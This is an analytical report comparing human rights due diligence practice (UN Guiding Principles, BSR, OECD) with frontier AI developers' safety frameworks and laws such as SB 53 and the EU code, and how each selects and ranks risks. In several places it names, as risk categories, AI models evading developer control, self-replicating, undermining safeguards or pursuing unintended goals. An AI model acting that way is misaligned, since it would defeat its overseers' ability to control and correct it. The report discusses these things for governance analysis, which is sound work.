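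### The B-Tech papers and companies' own lists

BSR worked with the UN's B-Tech project on three papers about generative AI. One covers the value of the Guiding Principles for developing and deploying it, one classifies the human rights risks, and one describes what companies do in practice. BSR calls these papers the theoretical foundation of its own assessment, and B-Tech commented on that assessment. Agreement between BSR's list and the UN project's is therefore weak evidence that either is complete.

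Companies publish few human rights assessments that outsiders could use for comparison. BSR cites Microsoft's as an example, which covers the company's cloud and AI services for businesses. Meta's human rights report for 2022 listed eight salient risks across the company, including privacy, the best interests of children, and the right to life, liberty and security. A pandemic would come under the last of these, but that category covers harms ranging from an assault on one person to human extinction, so it gives a safety team very little help in deciding where to start.

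### The OECD guidance

The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which also summarizes the criticism. Under Step 2.4, a company should start with its most significant risks, "based on severity and likelihood".

The OECD bases significance on both likelihood and severity but doesn't say how to combine them. Step 2.4 doesn't give severity the extra weight it has under the UN's Interpretive Guide. The company decides what is most significant at the time and has to show that its process for deciding is credible. It can do this partly by consulting workers and other stakeholders and by publishing its reasons. Two developers could both comply even if one ranked loss of control first and the other ranked it tenth, provided each could defend its choice.

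The OECD's guidance brings catastrophic risks into ordinary due diligence. Its list of high-risk uses starts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, followed by critical infrastructure, education, mental health advice, hiring and border control. The OECD took the list from the European Union's AI Act and from a code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. That code also covers the risks of models copying themselves or training other models, which the OECD's list leaves out. The reason may only be that the list covers uses of AI, and a model escaping from its developer isn't a use.

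Other parts of the guidance would also help with an escape, and most would be familiar to an AI safety team. Under the guidance, a company should consider risks during development, including theft of the model and misuse by its own staff. It should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. If it isn't confident that it can train a safe model at the planned size, it could train a smaller one first. If severe harm is happening or significant harm is imminent, it should stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage the risk.

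OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that follows the OECD's work on business conduct, lobbied for two years for a strong text and was disappointed with the guidance. It objects that the guidance doesn't list, with detailed examples, the wide range of harms that AI does to human rights, workers, the environment and competition, and that it includes too little about repressive governments that use AI. According to Petterson, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD made a similar complaint and called the approach "risk-agnostic".

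These critics wanted more about labour rights and surveillance and did not mention extinction, but a more specific guide would also help with catastrophes. The present one identifies biological weapons as a high-risk area but gives no worked example of how to compare them with, say, biased hiring. Adding a few examples, marked as incomplete, would probably do more good than harm, even though a long list might date quickly and companies might ignore whatever wasn't on it. OECD Watch does see some value in the guidance, and expects the OECD to publish online cases that apply it to specific risks.

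### The developers' frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, described such risks as large-scale devastation ("for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage") that a model directly caused and that wouldn't have occurred without it.

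An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability to levels of safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level for which it had no adequate safeguards. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

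Anthropic reorganised its scaling policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has chapters on what the whole industry should do, the company's own safety roadmap, and risk reports, with rules for publishing the reports and having outsiders review them. It also keeps some thresholds, including the one for AI-accelerated progress that Anthropic, relying on a forecast, said it had met. A written assessment that outsiders can review is closer to human rights practice than a table of capability levels, although its subject is still catastrophic risk.

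OpenAI has the most explicit rules for what counts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, by which the company means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To become a "Tracked Category", which OpenAI tests for and has to guard against, a capability must meet all five of these criteria:

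- **Plausible:** somebody can identify a causal route from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm reaches the level of deaths, injuries or damage above.
- **Net new:** nobody could have brought about the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

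The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a second group, Research Categories, for capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. These include working autonomously for long periods, self-replicating, and undermining safeguards, which most accounts of loss of control depend on. OpenAI's criteria therefore exclude some catastrophes as well as everyday harms.

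The framework does address loss of control in another way, by covering OpenAI's internal use of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on an AI safety forum, praises the prominence of this coverage but criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, which makes the framework a weaker commitment than it looks.

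Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The third version, from September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI that speeds up AI research. It also includes an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

### The legal definitions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits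 without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers should find and manage it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Other features count towards the classification but aren't required, such as a harm that moves fast, sets off other harms, or is difficult to reverse. Signatories must assess four systemic risks: weapons of the kinds in SB 53, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights and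 to society as a whole.

The table compares how these documents select risks. The right-hand column holds conditions that have no equivalent among the severity criteria or likelihood.

| | Scale | Scope | Irremediability | Likelihood | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | Seriousness for the victim | Number of people, nearly always very large | Whether remedy restores the victim | Set aside | Harm to a recognised right |
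| OECD | Gravity | Reach, such as number of people | Limits on restoring people or environment | Considered with severity | Link to the company |
| OpenAI | Death, grave injury or economic damage | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Required unless harm is immediate | A plausible route | Measurable and net new |
| SB 53 | Death, serious injury or property damage | More than 50 people, or $1 billion | Not considered | Foreseeable and material | Single incident of a listed kind |
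| EU code | Harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Able to spread at scale | Counts but not essential | Estimated after selection | Specific to the most capable models |

### Present harms that the safety criteria filter out

OpenAI and California both measure catastrophe by deaths, injuries and financial loss. Under the Guiding Principles, scale can mean the gravity of any loss of rights, including humiliation, discrimination or imprisonment. A harm that leaves people alive, uninjured and not much poorer hardly counts under OpenAI's and California's narrower tests, however many people it affects.

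A hiring model that wrongly rejects 100,000 applicants from an ethnic minority causes discrimination on a national scale, but OpenAI's criteria would exclude this harm by a wide margin. Each applicant would have to lose a million dollars for the total to reach even $100 billion.

Sexual deepfakes are less clear-cut. Thousands of girls have suffered from them, and some of the psychological damage might reasonably count as grave injury. Image editors and early "undressing" apps existed before 2021, but nobody could then make such images as easily or as well as people can now, so part of the harm may be net new. One could argue that deepfakes meet most of the five criteria, but OpenAI doesn't treat them as a Tracked Category and presumably wasn't thinking of this kind of injury. California's definition excludes them, since none of its three kinds of incident resembles making a sexual image for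 a user.

SB 53 also excludes harm that accumulates one person at a time. If a chatbot's advice contributed to 5,000 suicides in a year, each after a separate conversation, this wouldn't be a catastrophic risk under the law, because no single incident would involve more than 50 people. A cyberattack that a model carried out by itself would count if it killed 51 hospital patients.

Developers do work on many of these harms under other policies. In October 2025, for example, as part of its work on mental health, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The criteria determine which harms fall under a company's most demanding release rules, but the company may still have a large team working on a harm they exclude.

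Nothing in the Guiding Principles supports the condition that a harm be new. It makes no difference to a rejected applicant whether an older program would have rejected them too. But the condition makes sense for a developer deciding whether to release a stronger model. If the previous model can already cause the harm, holding back the new one may prevent very little of it. Novelty is a good test of how much harm a release adds, but not of how much harm the company does overall.

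### The dispute over persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, in 2023, included persuasion. At the highest risk level, a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its new criteria and that it would address it in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning.

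*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a blog post about the change, accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but denies that this excuses the company. This is a good objection, because hospitals and vaccine makers would also have to respond to an engineered virus, yet OpenAI still tests whether its models could help somebody make one.

OpenAI's better argument is that persuasion is hard to measure. A short laboratory test can show whether a model changes people's opinions, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could swing an election. Yet five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, and the EU's code requires every signatory to assess it. The companies had access to much the same research and reached different answers mostly because they had set different conditions for including a risk in their frameworks.

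### Harms that neither practice handles well

Human rights assessments and AI safety frameworks treat mid-sized disasters inconsistently. The dam collapse at Brumadinho killed 270 people. If a model evaded its developer's control and caused an accident of that size, the accident would meet California's definition of a catastrophe but fall short of OpenAI's threshold of "thousands". A human rights assessor would regard 270 deaths as extremely severe, but none of BSR's 18 risks describes such an accident.

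Slow harms fit these frameworks even less well. Gradual disempowerment might be irremediable, which is enough to meet the last of OpenAI's criteria even though it isn't instantaneous. It might also be new and severe. It fails mainly because nobody has a test that a developer could run on a model to measure how much influence people will have lost twenty years later. It also falls outside California's definition, because no single incident causes it. BSR includes lost jobs and weaker critical thinking, which could both contribute to gradual disempowerment, but treats them as separate risks to different rights. Someone could follow all of these documents carefully and never assess the process as a whole.

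The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to covering gradual disempowerment. Its signatories have to look for risks to society as a whole and consider, among other features, whether a harm sets off others. But gradual disempowerment isn't clearly among the four risks the code names, so a developer would have to look for it on its own initiative.

### What a fixed threshold does

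A ranking always has something at the top, even if every risk on it is trivial. A company can use it to decide where to start, but not whether any risk is serious enough to stop a release. With a fixed threshold, a company might find that no risk exceeds it or that five do. If five do, the company has to deal with all of them, whatever their order.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that its Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level in any category. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards for release.

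In a human rights ranking, an assessor might have placed cyberattacks above disinformation and below sexual images of children, then moved them up a place or two when Astra's results came in. Their new rank would not have called for any particular safeguard. Under the threshold, OpenAI only had to decide whether the model could do what the threshold described, not whether cyberattacks were worse than other harms.

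A threshold based on capability avoids much of the difficulty with unknown odds, because OpenAI can test whether Astra finds security flaws. But harm depends on more than capability. A hospital can use the same skill to find and fix flaws in its own network, and the threshold is the same whether a model's users are mostly criminals or mostly defenders.

A company can also rewrite a threshold as its model approaches it. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra had come close to the Critical level. The breach was a reason to make the rules stricter, and Constantin reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, so OpenAI was not simply trying to loosen the rules. Two weeks later, OpenAI said Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.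 Still, the company that sets the threshold also runs the tests and wants to sell the model. Rankings are at least as easy to adjust, and outsiders would find the change harder to notice because they have no published threshold to compare with the result.

A company can also use a threshold to decide when to turn to something else, as with the safety standard for mine-waste dams. The danger is that the company treats everything below the threshold as needing no further work. Under the Guiding Principles, no level of harm to people's rights is simply acceptable. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier promise to keep risks "below acceptable levels", at least if the promise is read as covering all the harm a model does.

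Thresholds and rankings can work together. The OECD recommends that companies set risk-tolerance thresholds. These help companies classify severity and likelihood as low, medium or high, and they trigger particular responses or deeper investigation. A developer could use thresholds to decide whether to release a model and a ranking to decide what to work on after release.

### Why the lists differ

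There is some direct evidence that expertise matters. BSR says that many AI companies base their rules on ethical principles such as fairness and transparency, partly because they recruit from universities and lack staff with human rights training. It cites B-Tech's paper on company practice and a report from Chatham House, a British policy institute. This helps explain why a safety team might never think of using scale, scope and irremediability. On the human rights side, BSR mentions consulting digital rights groups, technical experts and people who work on responsible AI. It isn't clear whether any of them knew much about pathogens or loss of control, so a lack of that expertise is only a reasonable guess.

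The kind of evidence each side accepts is better documented. BSR says it chose its categories from its experience of assessing generative AI products. This method finds problems that have occurred or nearly occurred with such products, so it can leave out risks such as a pandemic, which no product has yet caused. OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable with a test of the model, which favours skills such as biology and hacking over effects that appear only when millions of people use a product. BSR treats the difficulty of measuring how far AI-generated misinformation influences people's beliefs as something that increases the risk, whereas under OpenAI's criteria that difficulty is a reason to leave a risk out.

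Clients probably influence what BSR's list leaves out through the kind of assessment they commission. A company usually commissions an assessment of one product, and the team responsible for a meeting summariser has little use for an analysis of extinction risk. BSR then generalises from many such assessments. It says that it drew on them, but doesn't say that this narrowed the list. More than 100 of the world's largest technology companies are members of BSR, including Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but nothing suggests that they asked it to keep quiet about catastrophes. Developers often talk about catastrophe themselves, and the list includes many harms that are more embarrassing for BSR's members, such as copied artwork, lost jobs and sexual images of children.

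Law can't explain how the gap began, because Anthropic published its policy in 2023, two years before California passed SB 53. GovAI describes frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for that law, for New York's RAISE Act and for the EU's AI Act, so the companies' idea of catastrophe shaped the legislation, at least in part. The legislation now influences the companies too. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code (OpenAI, 2026). A developer that has to show regulators its work on catastrophic risk will keep doing that work, but SB 53 doesn't require it to do a human rights assessment as well.

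The difference in starting points probably matters most. Human rights assessors look at how people use a product in a particular place and who gets hurt, while safety teams look at what a model can do before anyone has used it. Safety teams therefore miss many present harms, because a model that sorts CVs badly has no dangerous capability. Human rights assessors miss loss of control almost entirely, because it may not involve a product or a customer.

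The AI Act writes this division into law. Developers of the most capable models must assess systemic risks, while certain organisations that deploy high-risk systems, such as a welfare office that uses AI to decide who gets a benefit, must assess the effects on fundamental rights. Developers must also assess risks to fundamental rights, but only those specific to the most capable models. If an ordinary model discriminates against claimants, the welfare office is responsible for the assessment, and it may have nobody who understands how the model works.

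## Whether catastrophic risks displace present harms

Even if a developer has to put preventing extinction first, the Guiding Principles do not allow it to drop the case of someone who lost their benefits because of a biased model. It may make that person wait only if it cannot address both problems at once, a condition that a rich company will often struggle to meet.

### When a company may make people wait

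Principle 24 applies only "where it is necessary to prioritize". According to the United Nations' commentary, a company needs an order of priority only when it can't address all its impacts at the same time. Any specific law also takes precedence over this order. A developer in the European Union can't postpone complying with the ban on sexual images made without consent because its engineers are working on pathogen risks.

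In a draft commentary on the Guiding Principles, Larry Catá Backer (2025) reads "necessary" in Principle 24 strictly, so that a company may rank its impacts only if it cannot address them all at once. Backer adds that ranking is "not the same as waiver", and notes that the draft of the Principles circulated in late 2010 lacked the reminder to address every impact, which now opens the commentary to Principle 24.

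The United Nations' Interpretive Guide describes companies that work in many different places, with complex supply chains and many partners, and face "legitimate resource and logistical constraints". A clothing firm with 3,000 suppliers, for example, can't inspect them all this month. A frontier developer faces fewer such constraints, because it has a handful of models, which it largely controls, and a great deal of money. If its revenue is $10 billion a year and it employs fifty people to combat sexual deepfakes, at $600,000 each per year, the team costs $30 million, or 0.3% of revenue.

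A developer can take in billions in revenue and still lose money, but under Principle 19 a company's budget should allow it to respond effectively to the harms it has found. A company that gives its safety team very little and then argues that the team has to choose among those harms has itself created the need to choose. That argument is especially weak if the company is spending billions on its next training run.

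### What is actually scarce

Few people understand both virology and language models, and money can't immediately increase their number. Hiring one usually means taking them from someone else who is trying to prevent the same disaster. But work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms mostly need different specialists, since a virologist is not much use for catching deepfakes and an expert on child abuse can't design a secure test environment. They compete more for the people and equipment they share, such as the engineers who train filters, computing power and the executives who approve a launch.

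Time before a release is also short, but the developer chooses the date. If three weeks are enough to test for dangerous biological capabilities or for discrimination but not both, the developer can delay the release by another three weeks. A rival's launch is a commercial reason not to wait, and it is doubtful that such a reason makes the time constraint "legitimate" in the Guide's sense. Waiting doesn't help people whom the current model is already harming, so the developer also needs staff to address those harms.

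Ranking tasks makes sense only when they compete for the same scarce resource. A person who lost their benefits mostly needs a caseworker to reopen the decision and an engineer to explain the model's output. The risk of extinction is a reason to delay that help only if the same engineer is also building a pathogen filter.

Politicians' attention may be the scarcest resource, since a parliament might pass only one major AI law in several years. Principle 24 doesn't govern how a parliament uses its time, but companies influence this by lobbying, and under the commentary to Principle 11 they should not undermine a state's ability to meet its own human rights obligations. A developer would be undermining that ability if it played up the risk of extinction to keep a law against discrimination off the agenda.

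### The charge of distraction

Critics think concern about catastrophic risks is already displacing attention to present harms. *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, published in 2024 by the digital rights group Access Now, objects to the growing influence of organisations focused on existential risk, many of them backed by billionaires. Access Now argues that these organisations draw public attention and "regulatory energy" away from surveillance, online violence against women and child abuse images, towards "science fiction risks that will never materialize". The journal *Nature* made a similar complaint in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

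*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions why wealthy people in the global North should decide that extinction is the most important risk, when disinformation has already done damage in countries such as Kenya. But it also finds that the usual list of immediate harms describes the global South's situation poorly.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. In its version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, gives more influence to executives who want to regulate themselves, focuses companies on future dangers, and leads to laws aimed at future systems. These effects then draw effort away from present harms. The paper finds little support for most of this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and technology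 executives already had plenty of influence before anyone in government discussed extinction. On legislation, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

The veto is weaker evidence now, because California passed SB 53 a year later. Swoboda and colleagues also cite signs that interest in AI ethics, and funding for it, grew or held steady as talk of extinction increased. But interest in all AI topics grew after ChatGPT, and nobody knows how much more the ethics groups would have received without the talk of extinction. One of the paper's authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The paper accepts that some trade-offs are real. For instance, cleaning biased material out of training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

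A decision in Britain looks more like displacement, though it moved attention from one present harm to another, and worries about extinction probably weren't the main cause. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also gave it a team on criminal misuse, including child abuse images.

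The opposing argument is that neglecting catastrophic risks also fails the victims of present harms. A girl harmed by a deepfake can also die in a pandemic, and poor countries would probably get help last. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a Covid vaccine. Some human rights organisations see no need to choose between addressing present harms and catastrophic risks. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023) discusses uncontrolled AI as a possible existential threat, followed immediately by disinformation, discrimination and lost jobs.

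Much of the disagreement depends on Access Now's phrase "will never materialize". Few people would call flood defences a distraction from poverty in a town that might flood. Any time a regulator spends on imaginary risks is wasted, even if nobody neglects a present harm as a result. But if the risks are real, the critics need to show that the time would otherwise have gone to something more urgent.

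### Three experiments on public concern

The claim that catastrophic risks displace present harms can be partly tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

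Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same for every group that read them. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

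Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group rated as more likely than catastrophe.

One result did suggest that existential headlines distract from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be chance. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way on that rise, so a true drop of more than about 0.2 would be surprising. However, the third experiment did not repeat the second exactly,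 because participants in the second rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind and those in the third rated them all.

This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. It is much weaker evidence about governments and companies. The main results are ratings, and a participant can rate every harm highly, but a minister with time for one bill has to choose between them. Participants also read only five headlines, whereas Access Now's complaint concerns years of lobbying and funding aimed at a few thousand officials.

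### Evidence since then

Later work has not filled the gap. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, treats the question as contested. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the idea that catastrophic risks distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

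*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March. The survey measured how large people thought the existential risk was, how confident they were, and how much priority they gave to reducing it. It didn't measure concern about present harms, so it can't show whether one kind of concern replaced the other.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, found that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public engagement, while concern rose when people heard about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If that is right, warnings of extinction can't be diverting much public attention from present harms, because they attract little of it. They could still influence a small number of officials.

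Experts seem less fixated on catastrophe than critics fear. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts chose the three areas that worried them most from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization and disinformation, with loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth. Even the top area was chosen only about twice as often as the 12.5% expected by chance. Choosing three areas is closer to the decision a minister faces than rating each area would be. But the survey was conducted only once, so it can't show whether concern about catastrophic risks is displacing concern about present harms. Detecting that would require tracking what ministries, foundations and AI companies spend over time.

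### Whether harms add up across people

If a developer's team can build only one of two safeguards, it matters whether many people's claims can add up to outweigh one person's. Utilitarians think they always can, but many philosophers who take individual rights seriously disagree.

In 1977 John Taurek argued that the number of people saved should not count. Given a drug that could save either one person or five others, he would have tossed a coin, because nobody suffers five deaths. T. M. Scanlon starts from what we can justify to each person separately. As Suikkanen summarises Scanlon's view, an act is right if we can justify it to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician at a television station is getting painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a football match. Scanlon thinks they should free him however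 many millions are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as the technician's.

Alex Voorhoeve's limited aggregation is a compromise that lets lesser claims add up against a greater one only if each is strong enough to be relevant to it. Enough lost limbs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by asking what a person could decently refuse to give up for someone else. It would be wrong to let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches don't count against a life.

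The Guiding Principles conflict with Taurek's view, because scope, one of their severity criteria, depends on the number of people affected. Limited aggregation fits the Principles fairly well and would settle some of the conflicts that the severity criteria leave open. Under it, ten million slightly wrong train times could never outrank one suicide. But a hundred thousand job applicants whom a biased model has shut out of work might outrank one victim of a deepfake, provided that years without work are grave enough to be relevant to what the victim suffered.

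### One journalist and eight billion people

These theories are harder to apply when the harm is only a possibility. Suppose a government is using a developer's model to identify an anonymous journalist, whom it will certainly torture. The developer has also exposed each of the world's 8 billion people to a 1 in a million risk of death. Its engineers can prevent only one of these harms.

A one-in-a-million risk to each of the 8 billion people could take two forms. If each person's risk is independent, like the side effect of a drug, the developer can expect about 8,000 deaths, almost certainly between 7,700 and 8,300. If everyone shares a single risk, as with extinction, the expected number of deaths is also 8,000, but there is a 999,999 in a million chance that nobody dies and a 1 in a million chance that everybody does.

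Someone who simply adds up expected harm will protect the 8 billion in both cases. Johann Frick's ex ante approach judges each person's complaint by their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. A 1 in a million chance of death is roughly the risk of ten American car journeys, based on a figure cited in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024). Next to certain torture, that risk is no more relevant than a headache, so the ex ante approach puts the journalist first in both cases.

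On the ex post approach, we instead consider who will end up harmed. When the risks are independent, about 8,000 people will die, though we don't know which ones, and their claims together outweigh the journalist's. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that a shared risk is different. In Curran's example, a philanthropist can either save ten patients who will otherwise die, or halve a 1 in a million chance that an AI catastrophe kills a country's 100 million people. The second option saves fifty lives in expectation. But the philanthropist couldn't tell the ten that someone else would probably die if they were treated, because almost certainly nobody would. Curran concludes that people who are sceptical about adding up claims should save the ten.

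Francis disagrees with both approaches. Francis tests the ex ante view with a lottery that will kill 800 of New York's 8 million people unless we stop it, and a Californian who will certainly die if we do. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so on the ex ante view we should save the Californian and let the 800 die. Francis argues against the ex post view that the strength of one person's claim can't depend on how many other people are in the same position. On Francis's own view, a risk of death is always relevant to a certain death, because death is what the person stands to suffer, though a smaller risk carries less weight.

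| View | Whom to protect if the risks are independent | Whom to protect if everyone shares one risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add up expected harm | The 8 billion | The 8 billion |
| Ex ante | The journalist | The journalist |
| Ex post, with Curran's argument | The 8 billion | The journalist |
| Francis | The 8 billion | The 8 billion |

Francis has the stronger argument, at least for a shared risk. My chance of dying is no smaller because my neighbours would die with me, and it is hard to see why I should lose my claim to protection because they share the risk. Curran's best reply is that nobody will experience an average over outcomes, and that we owe the journalist a justification in terms of what is likely to happen. Anyone who accepts that reply would also have to apply it to a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, since nobody is likely to die in that case either.

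Frick doesn't treat the ex ante approach as the whole of morality, and accepts that concern for people's wellbeing can sometimes favour the larger number. In *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, Ossenkopp (2026) objects to views like Frick's using cases where people's fates depend on each other, and an extinction risk is an extreme case of this. Zameska describes a reading of Scanlon's theory on which the full harm counts whatever its probability. This reading has much the same effect as the severity-first rule, and the same drawback, since almost every useful activity carries a tiny chance of killing someone.

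A 1 in a million chance is also far below most estimates for AI. Curran's argument depends on how much a safeguard reduces the risk, not on the size of the initial risk. If a safeguard removed a tenth of the superforecasters' median risk of 0.38% for extinction by 2100, each person's chance of death would fall by about 1 in 2,600. In a 2010 American study, a living kidney donor's chance of dying within three months of the operation was slightly lower, at roughly 3 in 10,000, and hardly anyone thinks that people have a duty to give a kidney to a stranger. (Donors also lose a kidney, so the comparison isn't exact.) By Voorhoeve's test, a risk of that size may well be relevant to a certain death, and 8 billion relevant claims would easily outweigh that death.

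Most of these examples are about rescue, whereas the developer has created both dangers itself. Frick thinks it can be right to vaccinate a hundred million children with a vaccine that has a one in a million chance of killing each child, because every child is better off taking that chance. A developer might defend the risk from its models in the same way. But a farmer with no electricity bears as much extinction risk as the developer's best customer and may get nothing in return, so the developer can't honestly offer the farmer that justification.

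### Vulnerable groups and gross abuses

Two parts of the Guide seem to favour present harms. When a company ranks its impacts, it should consider the vulnerability of groups such as children, women, indigenous peoples and minorities, and whether a delay in responding could hurt them disproportionately. Both considerations raise the priority of harms such as a deepfake of a schoolgirl or a hiring model rejecting an applicant because of their ethnicity. They are a weaker reason to rank these harms above extinction, which would kill people in vulnerable groups too.

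However, vulnerable people are also the most likely victims of most catastrophes short of extinction. A pandemic kills a larger share of the old and the sick, and it does more damage where there are few hospitals. A company that considers vulnerability only for harms whose victims it can already identify will overlook these people. The Guide doesn't say how much weight vulnerability should have, so considering it probably works best for choosing between harms that would otherwise rank about equally.

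The instruction "always" to give priority to the risk of gross abuses is much stronger, but it doesn't help the developer choose between two risks that are both gross abuses. Torture is on the Guide's list, so the journalist's case gets priority. Genocide is also on the list, so the same priority goes to the risk that somebody will use a model to make a pathogen to wipe out an ethnic group.

Loss of control fits the list badly because it may involve no human perpetrator. The Guide does extend the term to other violations that are "grave and systematic", for example because of their scale, but it is debatable whether an accident is a violation. Backer notes that it is unclear whether the Guide uses these terms in their legal sense or more loosely. Read literally, the instruction could rank a deliberate massacre above an accident that killed a thousand times as many people, which would be hard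 to justify.

Principle 23 suggests a better reading, which is that a company should treat the risk of gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance. Companies don't normally postpone legal compliance until they have dealt with other risks. A bank, for example, doesn't finish its fire safety work before it obeys the law on money laundering. The developer could today cut off the government that is hunting the journalist, without taking any virologists away from other work. Real cases will often be like this, since a company can end a contract without a research programme.

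### When one safeguard causes another harm

Protective measures can also conflict in ways that more money and staff won't resolve. To stop people from using a model to make weapons, a developer may want to monitor what users ask, but this would intrude on the privacy of users, many of whom will have told the chatbot things they wouldn't tell a friend.

In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), the Human Rights Committee said that any interference with privacy must be proportional to its aim and necessary in the circumstances. An interference is necessary if no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim, and proportional if the protection gained is worth the privacy lost. This test binds states, but a company that claims to respect privacy can sensibly use it too.

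Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot in a week and ten of them want help with a biological weapon. A filter catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the other users. If staff read every flagged conversation, they will read the private messages of about 10,000 innocent people to find the nine who wanted help with a weapon.

The developer should first ask whether the model could simply refuse to answer, without anyone reading the conversation or keeping a record. This may be enough for a single dangerous question, in which case having a person read the conversation would fail the test of necessity. Refusal alone won't work against someone who splits a request into harmless-looking pieces over several days, because the filter has to check the pieces together. The developer could keep records only of detailed questions about dangerous pathogens, delete them after a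 month, and run a second filter on them before any person reads them.

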